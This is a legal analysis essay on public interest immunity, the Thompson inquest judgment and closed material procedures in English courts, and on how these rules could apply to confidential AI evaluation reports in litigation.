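A coroner investigates a death and does not choose between two sides, so no party has to show that the documents would help its case. In Northern Ireland, the police must give the coroner everything potentially relevant, and the coroner decides what to disclose. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens pointed out that a mistake about disclosure is more dangerous in an inquest. In a civil case, the government can protect a secret by conceding the claim, and a prosecutor can drop a charge, but nobody can withdraw the documents from an inquest.

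Their judgment of 17 December 2025 is now the main authority on how a court should treat a minister's claim. It arose from the inquest into the killing of Liam Paul Thompson, which opened in 1995 but did not begin hearing evidence until April 2023. The coroner, Louisa Fee, wanted to know whether anyone in the security forces had passed information to the killers. She also had to investigate the hole in the barrier that the killers came through, which local people said they had warned the police about on the day of the murder.

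Fee could reach findings only if she heard all the evidence before 1 May 2024, a deadline Parliament had set for inquests into deaths from the Northern Ireland conflict. In March she upheld the government's claim to immunity for all seven police folders, but she thought she could safely release a gist of the seventh.

Fee sent a draft to the police's lawyers but not to the minister. On 7 March, counsel for the police told her at a closed hearing that nobody could safely summarise the folder. Later that day, the Chief Constable wrote that he objected only to the wording. She decided to release the draft, and both the Chief Constable and the Northern Ireland Secretary challenged her in the High Court.

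On 21 March, the Chief Constable proposed a second version, which he considered too general to do any harm. Fee adopted it in April. The Northern Ireland Secretary still objected, citing the government's policy of neither confirming nor denying that somebody was an informer. The government follows this policy because if it denies the claim in one case, its silence in the next will look like an admission. Nobody had named a suspected informer in Thompson's case, but the government argued that even a vague summary could reveal whether an informer or a secret method had played a part.

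The High Court upheld Fee's decisions on both gists, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. These judges treated the case as an ordinary judicial review, asking whether a coroner could lawfully and rationally have decided as she did. By then the inquest could not be finished because of the deadline.

The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the government's appeal and forbade the release of either gist.

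### Who judges the harm, and who strikes the balance

Lord Sales and Lord Stephens separated the harm that disclosure would do from the decision whether to disclose. A court must accept the minister's assessment of the harm unless it is irrational, has no supporting evidence or ignores relevant matters. A judge who thinks the minister has exaggerated the danger must still accept the assessment if a reasonable minister could have reached it.

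Fee had given "proper regard" to the certificate and then decided that the risk was smaller than the minister said. She never found that his assessment was irrational or unsupported, so she had to accept that disclosure carried a real risk of serious harm. Under an earlier ruling on the inquest into Alexander Litvinenko's death, a coroner could reject the government's view for "cogent or solid reasons". The Supreme Court thought this formula could mislead, because a judge might have a seemingly solid reason to disagree with a rational assessment. A court that rejects the minister's view must explain why.

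The court then strikes the balance itself. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens treated this as a question of law with one correct answer, so the first court has no discretion and an appeal court must strike the balance again. A court hearing a judicial review of a coroner's ruling on immunity must do the same, although courts reviewing a decision normally leave it alone if it is rational. The High Court and the Court of Appeal had therefore asked the wrong question.

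The Supreme Court found six errors in Fee's decisions. She applied the wrong test to the minister's assessment. She assumed that the gists removed the danger, leaving nothing to balance, and when she struck a balance in case she was wrong, she counted only a limited risk to national security. She also treated the Chief Constable as the person claiming immunity, did not ask the minister about the gists before deciding, and ignored the approaching deadline, which greatly weakened the case for releasing anything.

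The Chief Constable had argued that independent public bodies may disagree about harm and that a court can settle the disagreement. The Supreme Court told such bodies to consult each other first. If they still disagree, the court should normally follow the body with primary responsibility for the interest at stake. For national security, that is usually the Secretary of State. According to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *Public Interest Immunity and Inquests*, this guidance is likely to be particularly useful to coroners.

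A similar disagreement could arise over an AI evaluation. The AI Security Institute might think a summary was harmless while an intelligence agency feared it would help hackers. On this approach, they should try to agree before going to court. If they could not, the Institute's view would not necessarily prevail, despite its technical knowledge, because the responsible minister can collect the views of every agency concerned.

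Courts defer to a minister only on the harm from disclosure, and the minister can be right about that even if the documents are wrong. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens recognised that the coroner's analysis might show a gist to be inaccurate or irrelevant. An irrationality test would also be a poor check on an evaluation's accuracy, because a reasonable official could easily believe a score that later proved to come from a faulty test.

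### Why the gists failed

A court that has upheld a claim to secrecy must strike the balance again before it allows a gist, or summary, of the documents, because the gist would replace them as the evidence. The court has to ask what the gist would contribute to the case. The more it leaves out to protect the secret, the less it may contribute.

Both gists were very short, and Lord Sales and Lord Stephens described them as summaries "at a very high level of abstraction". They did not think Fee could have used either to make a finding about how Thompson died. Nor would the gists have led to further inquiries, because the government would have raised the same objections to those. If a gist adds almost nothing to the investigation, it is hard to see how the public interest could favour releasing it.

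The judges raised this as a serious doubt, but their decision did not rest on it alone. When they struck the balance themselves, they relied on the inquest being unable to finish and Fee lacking the evidence to do her job. Thompson's family might still have valued official confirmation of even a little of what had happened, and the Court of Appeal had thought disclosure would reassure them. The Supreme Court replied that an untested summary, left "hanging in the air" with no findings to follow, would encourage rumour. It left open the possibility of releasing a gist that conclusively answered a central question, such as who the dead person was, even if the inquest could not finish.

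A one-line public statement that an AI model "passed" its safety tests has the same weakness as the gists. It omits which tests the model took, what score counted as a pass, and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. A court deciding whether the model was dangerous could learn almost nothing from it. A gist giving the number of questions, the threshold, the score and the test's known faults would be much more useful and might still reveal nothing that helped an attacker. But if the dispute was over what a minister had been told before making a decision, evidence that officials had reported only that the model "passed" might be important, whether or not the report was true.

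### The case against so much deference

Deb, Murray and Tan, in *Legacy Issues*, argued the day after the judgment that the court had left coroners very little to decide. The coroner strikes the balance in principle, but one side has "near conclusive weight" from the start. Appeal courts normally reconsider a decision to scrutinise the government more closely. In their view, the Supreme Court has turned this power into a way of correcting judges who do not defer enough. They also asked how summaries too vague to support any finding could damage national security, which the court did not explain. Two of the three disclosed that they sit on the board of the Committee on the Administration of Justice, which represented Thompson's brother Eugene.

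That committee, Amnesty International UK and Relatives for Justice joined the International Federation for Human Rights in its statement *Supreme Court Thompson ruling could enable Secretary of State to conceal involvement* (2025). They fear ministers will use the ruling to hide state agents' part in killings. Daniel Holder, the committee's director, pointed out that ministers are ultimately responsible for the agencies that ran those agents. Amnesty's Gráinne Teggart said that national security "cannot be a blank cheque to conceal state wrongdoing".

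The court's reasons for deference partly address this. Lord Sales and Lord Stephens said that a minister can consult all the agencies involved, while a judge sees only one case. An informer working for Britain in another country might be frightened by a disclosure in Belfast, and a coroner could not judge that risk. Ministers are also democratically responsible for national security. Deference does not excuse a vague claim, as the judges' criticism of the MI5 officer's statement shows.

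These are good reasons for not letting a judge guess at the danger, but they do not address the case of a minister whose own department would be embarrassed by disclosure. A court applying the irrationality test would reject a claim with no evidence behind it, but would be much less likely to reject one that exaggerated a real danger. Almost any detailed document about intelligence, or about an AI model's ability to hack, carries some real danger. The minister responsible for the AI Security Institute could be in this position if one of its evaluations was both hazardous to publish and badly done. The court could still order disclosure if the evidence was important enough to doing justice in the case, but it would have to assume that the harm was as serious as the minister said.

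The criticism about the vague gists is harder to answer. The Supreme Court heard argument in a closed session but decided it did not need to give a closed judgment, so there are no secret reasons that might explain the harm. It reasoned that it had to accept the minister's assessment, and that the gists had too little value as evidence to outweigh it. This is consistent, but the family still has no explanation of what a few abstract sentences would have revealed.

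Lord Sales and Lord Stephens suggested that a statutory inquiry could examine all the evidence in closed sessions, or that the government's commission on the conflict could review the case. Deb and colleagues doubt that either would tell the family much, because ministers could still block the disclosure of sensitive findings.

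## Whether a company's evaluation results could qualify for immunity

A court weighs secrecy against justice only after somebody has identified a public interest in secrecy. A developer's fear of embarrassment or competition is a private interest, and the House of Lords held in the 1970s that confidentiality alone is no ground for immunity. The most dangerous parts of an evaluation report could still qualify, because publishing them would harm people outside the company. Courts can protect trade secrets in other ways that keep the evidence in the case but limit who can read it.

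### Information given in confidence

In the early 1970s, Alfred Crompton Amusement Machines disputed its purchase tax with the customs authorities. Officials had collected confidential information about other businesses, much of it under statutory powers, and the company wanted to see it to check whether the officials had calculated the tax correctly. The head of the department objected, according to ICLR's *Alfred Crompton Amusement Machines Ltd. and Customs and Excise Commissioners (No. 2)* (1973).

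In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning reasoned that anyone who receives another person's documents in confidence may refuse to produce them. The House of Lords did not accept that reason. Lord Cross said that confidentiality was "not a separate head of privilege", though it could matter a good deal to a claim of public interest immunity. He still upheld the claim. The other businesses had supplied the information because officials had the power to demand it, and he thought they would resent the department passing it on, which could make the tax harder to administer and so harm the public.

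The AI Security Institute could adapt this argument to protect what developers tell it. Its argument would be stronger in one respect, because a developer that shares results voluntarily can stop, whereas many of the businesses in *Alfred Crompton* had no choice. But those businesses were not parties to the dispute. If the developer were the defendant, it would benefit from hiding evidence about its own product, so a judge would probably be less sympathetic.

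The Lords had already protected a regulator's sources in *Regina v Lewes Justices ex parte Secretary of State* (1972). The Gaming Board, which vetted people applying to run gambling businesses, had received a letter about an applicant named Rogers. He wanted to use the letter in a libel prosecution, but the judges kept it out of evidence because people might stop writing to the Board if their letters could end up in court, just as informers might stop talking to the police.

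Lord Reid said that public interest immunity was not a privilege in the ordinary sense. Lord Simon explained that once a court has decided that secrecy matters more than disclosure, nobody can waive the immunity, not even the government. Suppose the victim of a cyberattack sues an AI developer, and a secret evaluation suggests that the developer's model could not have carried out the attack. If the court has upheld the government's claim to immunity for the evaluation, the developer cannot use it in its defence, even if it ran the test itself.

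### A charity's informant

Both of those cases concerned government bodies, but *D v National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children* (1977) concerned a charity, the NSPCC. In December 1973, somebody told the charity that a woman had been beating her 14-month-old daughter. An inspector visited and found the child healthy and well cared for. The mother, whom the courts called Mrs D, said the shock had damaged her health. She sued the charity for negligence, arguing that it should have checked the complaint before sending anyone, and asked for the informant's name.

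A majority of the Court of Appeal ordered disclosure because it thought only central government could rely on this kind of immunity. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Lord Diplock compared the charity's informants to police informers. The charity's director had given unchallenged evidence that far fewer people would report abuse without a promise of anonymity. Parliament had also given the charity a public role by making it the only body, apart from local councils and the police, that could ask a court to take a child into care.

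The charity's lawyers had asked for a much broader rule, under which a court would weigh any public interest in secrecy that a party could identify. Lord Hailsham thought this would make the law uncertain. He preferred to extend the existing categories by analogy, although he accepted that they "are not closed". A developer would therefore have to show that its case closely resembled one in which the courts already allowed immunity. Arguing that secrecy would be good for AI safety would not be enough.

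The complaint about Mrs D was false, but the informant stayed anonymous. Lord Simon acknowledged that the rule could protect malicious or even deranged informers as well as public-spirited ones. Mrs D argued that the charity had failed to check the complaint, and the ruling deprived her of evidence on that point. Somebody who sued over a badly run AI evaluation could have the same problem.

The need to test an accusation sometimes outweighs confidentiality. Burrows, in *In the public interest?*, discusses a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court ordered disclosure of a confidential allegation of child abuse, giving great weight to a young girl's interest in having it "properly investigated and tested". An opponent of secrecy could make a similar argument for disclosing an AI evaluation if a person's safety depended on whether it was right.

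The older cases also conflict on close calls. Lord Cross said in *Alfred Crompton* that a court should uphold secrecy when the arguments are fairly evenly balanced, but Lord Edmund-Davies said in the NSPCC case that a court should order disclosure if the balance left the matter in doubt.

### Which parts of a report could qualify

A claim to immunity can cover only part of an evaluation report, because a court can order a party to produce some pages and allow it to withhold others. Where immunity is unlikely, the court can often restrict the documents to a confidentiality ring, a small group of named people who may read them.

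| Part of the report | Possible public interest in secrecy | Likely strength of the claim | Other ways to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological or cyber detail | National security and public safety | Strong, if a minister explains the danger | A very small confidentiality ring, if the risk allows |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Preventing attacks until users install a repair | Strong at first, then weaker | Delaying disclosure |
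| Test tasks | Keeping a government test useful | Uncertain, and weaker for a company's own test | Access for independent experts only |
| Trade secrets | None, unless disclosure would also damage a public function | Weak | Confidentiality ring or private hearing |
| Bare conclusion | Usually none | Very weak | Rarely necessary |

Hazardous detail has the strongest claim to immunity. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are like the submarine plans in the 1942 case, because revealing their contents would cause the harm. In the NSPCC case, Lord Simon said that courts would almost always treat a minister's certificate as conclusive on national security "in its strictest sense". But a report on a biological test may also include many harmless pages, and those would not qualify.

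The danger of a weakness depends partly on who uses the vulnerable system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and the company published details of both.

It treated a later discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not say which algorithms were weak or publish their methods. They settled these limits with officials, so no judge had to weigh them.

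If those findings mattered to an English court case, a minister would have a strong claim to immunity for the methods, because they could help an attacker. That claim should weaken as organisations adopt encryption without the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish adopting it in the first half of 2027. Some danger might remain after that, because someone who had stored old encrypted messages could still try to read them. A claim to immunity for the existence of the weaknesses would almost certainly fail, because the companies and the government have already announced it.

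The announcements leave outsiders unsure how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions could be right if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit today.

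Test tasks are a harder case. The AI Security Institute could argue that disclosing its private questions would spoil its tests, much as the NSPCC argued that it depended on anonymous callers. But it would need evidence, and might have to explain why it could not write new questions. A developer would find it harder to make this argument about its own test, particularly if disclosure would mainly mean paying for a replacement.

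Trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, do not qualify for immunity merely because they are valuable. But they can receive some indirect protection. In *Alfred Crompton*, the court protected commercial information that the customs authorities held about other businesses, because releasing it could have harmed tax collection. A government institute might similarly persuade a court that disclosure would lead developers to stop showing it unreleased models. The immunity would be meant to protect the institute's work, but it would also protect the company's secrets.

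An evaluation's bare conclusion, such as a finding that a model has reached a danger threshold, normally gives an attacker little practical help. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company in that position might want to keep an alarming conclusion quiet, but a fall in its share price would be a private harm. The answer on immunity could change if the conclusion named a product with an unfixed vulnerability.

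### Who holds the copy

A developer could claim public interest immunity for its own evaluation report. England's Civil Procedure Rules let any person ask to withhold a document whose disclosure would damage the public interest, and they do not require a minister's certificate. But a company that called its own report too dangerous to produce would have an obvious motive for keeping it secret, and courts look to the government for evidence on national security. In practice, the developer would probably need a minister's support, as Cammell Laird had in the submarine case.

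A case about tax documents shows why the developer could not simply rely on the government's immunity. In *Lonrho Plc v Fayed and Others (No 4)* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that immunity did not apply to documents held by the taxpayer or the taxpayer's advisers, although Sir Thomas Bingham said that the courts give "very great weight" to keeping a taxpayer's documents confidential when the tax authority holds them.

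On that reasoning, a claim that developers would stop confiding in the Institute would protect the Institute's copy but probably not the developer's. If the claim is that the content is hazardous, the government should be able to ask to withhold the developer's copy too, because a recipe for a biological weapon is equally dangerous whichever party produces it in court.

The private auditor could also claim immunity without a minister, as the NSPCC did, but it would find it hard to show that it had a comparable public role. Lord Simon focused on the charity's function of protecting children and did not think it needed a legal duty to act, but he also relied on Parliament's recognition of that function. An auditor whose authority comes only from a contract with the developer lacks such recognition. It would have a stronger claim if a statute authorised it to test models. Otherwise, its best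 option would be to tell the government that somebody had asked for the report, so that a minister could decide whether to claim immunity.

The Institute has the best chance of claiming immunity. It is part of a government department, so a minister would normally sign the certificate, and immunity can cover documents that originated outside government. In *Tchenguiz & Ors v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (Eder, 2014), the disputed document was a presentation that Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank, had given to a prosecutor in Iceland in connection with lawsuits some of the claimants had brought against the bank. The Serious Fraud Office, a British prosecutor, had a copy and disclosed it to the claimants by mistake. The judge upheld the immunity claim, which was supported by a certificate, and refused to let the claimants use the presentation.

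Others may read a report that a developer gives the Institute. In Hansard (1976), a Treasury minister said that customs officials followed *Alfred Crompton* when other government bodies asked for their information. The minister understood the case to mean that the law did not prevent officials from sharing it if they thought this was in the public interest.

Sharing the report with an auditor would do little to weaken an immunity claim based on hazardous content, as long as the auditor kept it secret. If immunity can survive an accidental disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit, it should usually survive a controlled disclosure to an outside expert. But the developer or the Institute would find it harder to argue that nobody else could safely read the report after trusting one outsider with it. Sharing would do more to weaken a claim based on confidence between developers and government.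 The auditor's copy might have no more protection than the copies held by a taxpayer's advisers, and a non-disclosure agreement would not by itself defeat a court order to produce it.

### Confidentiality rings and private hearings

Courts regularly handle secrets that do not qualify for immunity. In a patent or competition case, each company may need to see the other's designs or prices. English courts usually deal with this through a confidentiality ring, a limited group of people who may read the sensitive documents. The parties agree on the members or the judge decides, and each member promises the court not to pass the contents on. A member who breaks that promise can be in contempt of court.

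A confidentiality ring normally includes outside lawyers and independent experts, and often a few of the receiving company's own staff. Judges are wary of excluding all staff, because a party that knows nothing of the evidence cannot instruct its lawyers properly. Unlike special advocates, the lawyers in a ring work for the party in the usual way, but they cannot discuss the documents with anyone outside the ring.

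Confidentiality rings also allow better checking of an AI evaluation than immunity does. In a ring, an expert for the other side could read the test tasks, look for scoring errors and examine the transcripts, then give evidence about what they found. The developer might have to let the expert read the material in a secure room instead of handing over a copy. Some material would be too dangerous to disclose even in this way, and the government could still claim immunity for it.

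The judge can also hear part of the case in private. English courts normally sit in public, but they may exclude the public when the proper administration of justice requires it, for example because the case involves national security or because publicity would destroy the confidentiality of the information. The judge can then publish a judgment that omits the sensitive passages.

Even without a special order, a party that obtains a document through disclosure may use it only for that case, unless the court gives permission or the disclosing party and the document's owner both agree. A campaign group that obtained an evaluation in a lawsuit therefore could not immediately publish it. The restriction normally ends once somebody has read the document out or referred to it at a public hearing, but the judge can extend it. Courts also look out for people who want documents for some purpose other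 than the case. In the NSPCC case, the first judge suspected that Mrs D mainly wanted to learn who the informer was, and Lord Hailsham said that the court must disregard any such purpose.

Legal duties of secrecy do not always prevent disclosure either. A statute forbids tax officials to reveal information about taxpayers, except in civil proceedings about the tax authority's work. Crimeline (2019) reproduces a ruling on this exception, where one issue argued was whether disclosure should come with "further conditions and controls".

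### Protective orders and the California lawsuit

In the United States, judges can issue protective orders, which work much like confidentiality rings. An order can specify who may read a document and what they may do with it, and it often restricts the most sensitive documents to outside lawyers and approved experts. In California, the party that wants the order has to show good cause, and the recognised reasons include protecting trade secrets and confidential research. Keeping a document secret after a party has filed it as evidence is harder, because the public has a right to see what judges rely on. The judge must find an interest strong enough to override that right, and must seal as little as possible.

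A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 could test how these rules apply to AI evaluations. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings.

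Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) accuses the companies of developing systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Unpublished evaluations would be relevant to this allegation because they test for these dangers. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) described the case the day after it was filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

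If the case continues, the nonprofits will probably ask for test results and transcripts, and the companies will probably ask for a protective order. English public interest immunity does not apply in California, and under *United States v. Reynolds*, only the government can claim the American state secrets privilege. Federal officials might intervene to claim it if the nonprofits asked for something like the cryptography findings.

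The companies would have to rely on trade-secret law and protective orders for the rest. The nonprofits' experts could then examine unpublished evaluations, perhaps from several competing developers at once. If they found a faulty test, they could tell the judge, but the order might prevent them from telling anyone else unless the evidence came out in open court.

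## What happens to the evidence after the ruling

If a court upholds a claim to public interest immunity, the judge must decide the case without the material, even if the judge read it to rule on the claim. The Court of Appeal stated this rule in 1999 in *Powell v Chief Constable of North Wales Constabulary*. For example, a judge who read an AI evaluation and saw that the testers had marked some answers wrongly could not rely on those errors after upholding the claim.

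Since 2013, judges in some civil cases have been able to use secret evidence under a closed material procedure (CMP), with a special advocate to challenge it. A CMP is more likely than immunity to expose a false finding, but the excluded party may be the person best able to spot a mistake.

### Claims that cannot be tried

Excluding the evidence can make a trial impossible. In *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), a registered police informer sued the police to be paid for information and help. The police denied owing him anything and denied that his information had led to the arrests and prosecutions he described. Settling the dispute would have required a court to examine confidential police intelligence, so the Court of Appeal threw the claim out. Lord Justice Laws said that only sweeping admissions by the police could have avoided this, and that a case which depends on one side giving in "cannot,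 in truth, be justly tried at all".

A dispute over an AI evaluation could end the same way. Suppose a security firm tests a model for the government and reports that the model can break into a widely used operating system. The government refuses to pay, saying the attack never worked. The court could hardly decide who was right without examining the attack, and if immunity kept the details out of evidence, the firm might get no trial.

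Such cases are rare. Lord Dyson (2011), in *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others*, said that *Carnduff* was the only one counsel had cited to the Supreme Court. In the same case, Lord Mance suggested that before ruling on immunity, a judge might consider whether withholding a document would end the case, because withholding it would then do more harm to justice.

### Why judges could not create closed trials

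The claimants in *Al Rawi* alleged that the British security services had been complicit in their detention and ill-treatment by foreign authorities, at Guantanamo Bay and elsewhere. The government estimated that it might hold 250,000 relevant documents and might have to consider claiming immunity for 140,000 of them, which could take three years. It proposed a closed procedure instead, with a secret defence and secret evidence. Its lawyers argued that immunity made the right result less likely because it removed relevant evidence from the trial. The parties settled before the Supreme Court heard the appeal, but the court decided it anyway because the principle was important.

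After a ruling on public interest immunity (PII), either both parties and the judge can use the documents or none of them can. In a closed procedure, the party that holds the documents can use them against an opponent who has never read them. Lord Dyson called a closed procedure "the very antithesis of a PII procedure" and held that only Parliament could introduce it into ordinary civil cases.

He also said that immunity causes no inequality between the parties. That is not quite right because, as the government's lawyers had pointed out, the party holding the documents still knows what they contain and can plan its case accordingly. For example, a developer sued over a cyberattack would know whether its own secret evaluation was damning, and could use that in deciding whether to settle.

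Lord Kerr warned that a judge who sees everything will not necessarily reach a fairer result. Evidence "which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead", he said, because one party largely controls what reaches the judge and in what form. Test scores are especially open to this. A judge who saw only one of Astra's two scores on OpenAI's private biology questions might have no reason to ask how the company had counted refusals.

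Lord Kerr also thought that immunity discouraged unnecessary secrecy, because a government that withholds a document cannot use it in its own defence. In a closed procedure, the government can keep the document secret and still rely on it.

The court left open whether the parties could agree to a closed procedure. Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have allowed one if the claimant consented and the court would otherwise have to throw the claim out. Lord Brown objected that the public also has an interest in open justice, which the parties cannot waive.

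### The Justice and Security Act 2013

Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, describes the government's reasons. Ministers said immunity would have excluded the evidence they needed, so they had to settle claims they might have won. They presented the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". They also accepted that immunity could harm claimants by hiding evidence of official misconduct from everyone on their side.

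The Act applies only in the High Court, the Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court and Scotland's Court of Session. A claim in a county court has to move to the High Court before the Act can apply. The Act excludes criminal cases, and the Supreme Court has held that this exclusion covers a challenge to a decision not to prosecute. The Act doesn't cover inquests either, so the coroner in the Thompson case could not have used it. Some tribunals, including those that hear freedom-of-information appeals, have their own rules for closed sessions.

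The Act covers only material whose disclosure would damage national security. Public interest immunity can also protect international relations, the economy and the prevention of crime. The Act does not define national security, but disclosing a working cyberattack or instructions for making a pathogen would almost certainly damage it. Disclosing a developer's training methods usually would not, and neither would disclosing test questions that were valuable only because nobody had seen them.

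A closed procedure starts with a declaration under section 6. A minister or any party can request one, and a judge can make one without a request. The minister must first have considered claiming immunity for the material on which the application is based. The judge must then be satisfied that, ignoring any possible immunity claim, a party would otherwise have to disclose material whose disclosure would damage national security. The declaration must also serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". It lets the government ask to withhold material, but does not itself allow anyone to withhold it.

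The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, but the excluded party almost always chooses the person, according to Chamberlain (2026) in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*. The party and the special advocate can talk freely until the government hands over the secret material. After that, the special advocate needs the court's permission to send the party a message, and the government can object to its contents. The party can still write to the special advocate, who can acknowledge the letter but cannot answer it without permission.

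The government next applies under section 8 to withhold particular material. The special advocate lists the passages that the excluded party should see, and the government replies. They often negotiate redactions or a gist before the judge rules on what remains in dispute. If disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the material. Farbey (2026) confirmed in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* that the Wiley balance does not apply here. An evaluation could therefore stay closed even if it were vital to the excluded party's case, although the judge could take it into account.

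If the court refuses the government permission to withhold a document, the government can still withhold it. But the judge can then bar it from relying on the document, or make it concede a point that the document might have helped the other side prove. The government told Ouseley that this had never happened.

Once the parties have finished disclosure, the judge must review the declaration and can revoke it. The trial then has open and closed parts. In the closed part, the special advocate can cross-examine witnesses and call evidence, so they could in principle ask a security-cleared expert to look for faults in an evaluation. The judge writes an open judgment and puts any reasoning whose disclosure would damage national security into a closed one, so a party that loses because of the secret evidence may never learn exactly why.

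When the government restricts a person's liberty, for example with a control order on a terrorism suspect, it must tell that person enough to answer the allegations. Courts have generally not applied this standard to people who bring their own claims under the 2013 Act. When the solicitor Fahad Ansari challenged the police's seizure of his work phone, the High Court held that he was not entitled to a "sufficient gist of the case against him", the Law Gazette reported. A campaign group challenging a decision about an AI model would probably be in the same position.

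Immunity is still available alongside the Act. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Saifullah PII ruling* (2022) decided an immunity claim in a case that already had a closed procedure, with the same special advocates. A court could therefore use one part of an evaluation as closed evidence and exclude another part completely.

### Secrets that do not concern national security

In *Al Rawi*, Lord Dyson recognised two narrow exceptions to the normal rules, for cases about the welfare of children and cases whose whole purpose is to protect a commercial interest. If a company sues to protect a secret process, full disclosure could destroy what it is trying to protect. Courts therefore limit disclosure to a confidentiality ring, at least in the early stages. But Lord Dyson knew of no such case in which a court had let one party rely at trial on evidence that the other could not see. A developer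 could restrict who read about its training methods, but it could not expect to rely on them at trial while keeping them from its opponent.

Judges also have a common-law power to hear closed evidence, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2018 in *R (Haralambous) v Crown Court at St Albans*, a case about police powers of search and seizure. When the police apply for a warrant, Parliament allows them to show the magistrate sensitive information without showing it to the person they want to search. If the High Court could not see that information, it would have to review the magistrate's decision on different evidence. The Supreme Court held that where Parliament has authorised a closed procedure for the original decision, the court reviewing that decision can use one too.

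A public inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by British forces in Afghanistan has since raised the question of how this power fits with the 2013 Act. In 2025, its chair, Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, held some hearings that were more restricted than its usual closed sessions. The evidence concerned someone who was shot in the head while asleep. A former senior officer, known as Witness IIA126, sought judicial review of the decision to exclude him and his lawyers, because he feared the inquiry might criticise him using evidence he could not answer.

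Mrs Justice Steyn ruled in November 2025 that the court had to follow the 2013 Act for national security material but could use the common-law *Haralambous* power for other sensitive evidence in the same case. According to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*, any national security material in a case would otherwise have prevented the court from using that power at all.

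Mrs Justice Farbey explained in August 2026 how a judge should decide what stays closed under the *Haralambous* power. The judge must weigh open justice against the harm from disclosure, and cannot simply adopt the inquiry chair's view. She weighed them herself and refused to release anything beyond what the special advocates had already agreed with the inquiry. The officer's lawyers had security clearance and asked to join a confidentiality ring, but she decided the material had to stay secret from them too. The court has yet to decide whether excluding them from the inquiry was lawful.

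The *Haralambous* power would matter for AI evaluations if Parliament created a regulator or tribunal that could hear evidence in closed sessions. A court reviewing that body's decisions might then be able to examine trade secrets and private test questions that fall outside the 2013 Act. Without that legislation, a court would have to use a confidentiality ring or, if the claim qualified, exclude the material under public interest immunity.

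### How often courts use closed procedures, and how long they take

Closed procedures are uncommon. In the year to 24 June 2025, courts received 13 applications for a declaration, 12 of them from ministers, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Courts made 16 declarations, seven of them in response to applications from earlier years, and revoked none. They gave five closed judgments and six open ones that decided the substance of a case. In three cases, they gave one of each.

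Some cases take many years. The police in Northern Ireland arrested Simone Higgins and Anthony Lee over offences linked to incendiary devices, and the two sued for wrongful arrest. The police applied for a declaration in January 2016 and got it that October. They asked to withhold particular material in June 2017, but the court did not rule on this until June 2021. The court dismissed the claims, giving a closed judgment in April 2025 and an open one in May, more than nine years after the first application. If a case about an AI model took that long, the model would probably be out of use before the court ruled.

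The LetterOne case was much faster. LetterOne, an investment group, challenged a government order under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 that required it to sell Upp, a broadband company. According to *L1T FM Holdings UK*, the minister relied partly on material that neither the claimants nor their lawyers could see. The minister applied for a declaration in April 2023, and the court made it in June. The court ruled on the secret material in February 2024 and gave open and closed judgments that November, 19 months after the first application. It upheld the order, and LetterOne appealed.

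The 2021 Act also covers investments in AI companies, so a secret evaluation could plausibly reach a court in the same way. But LetterOne's case was a judicial review, so the judge would not normally have to decide whether the evidence behind the order was correct. In a claim for damages, like Higgins's, the court must decide disputed facts. A closed procedure is therefore a better way to check a secret finding when the claim is for damages and the outcome depends on whether the finding is true.

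### The special advocates' objections

Special advocates themselves have made some of the strongest criticisms of closed procedures. In 2007 they told a parliamentary committee that the process "has absolutely nothing to do with the traditions of adversarial justice". Lord Dyson quoted this in *Al Rawi*, although he thought the committee's views might not take enough account of the safeguards in some legislation.

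Special advocates' main difficulty is that they cannot take instructions on the secret evidence. Lord Dyson accepted that this sometimes does little harm, because the excluded party may know nothing about the events. In other cases, the party could have explained a misleading document, and the special advocate and the judge might not realise this. A developer excluded from a hearing about its own model would know a great deal about it, and might see at once that the testers had used an old version or the wrong settings, whereas a lawyer without technical training might not think to ask.

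Ouseley reviewed the Act's first five years, 2013 to 2018. His report does not answer the objection in principle, because the government had asked him to examine how the Act worked in practice, not whether Parliament should have passed it. He counted 54 applications for a declaration, most of them successful. Courts had never used their discretion to refuse a declaration once the conditions were met, and the required reviews had never led to a revocation. Ouseley suggested that the prospect of a review might already have influenced how both sides handled disclosure.

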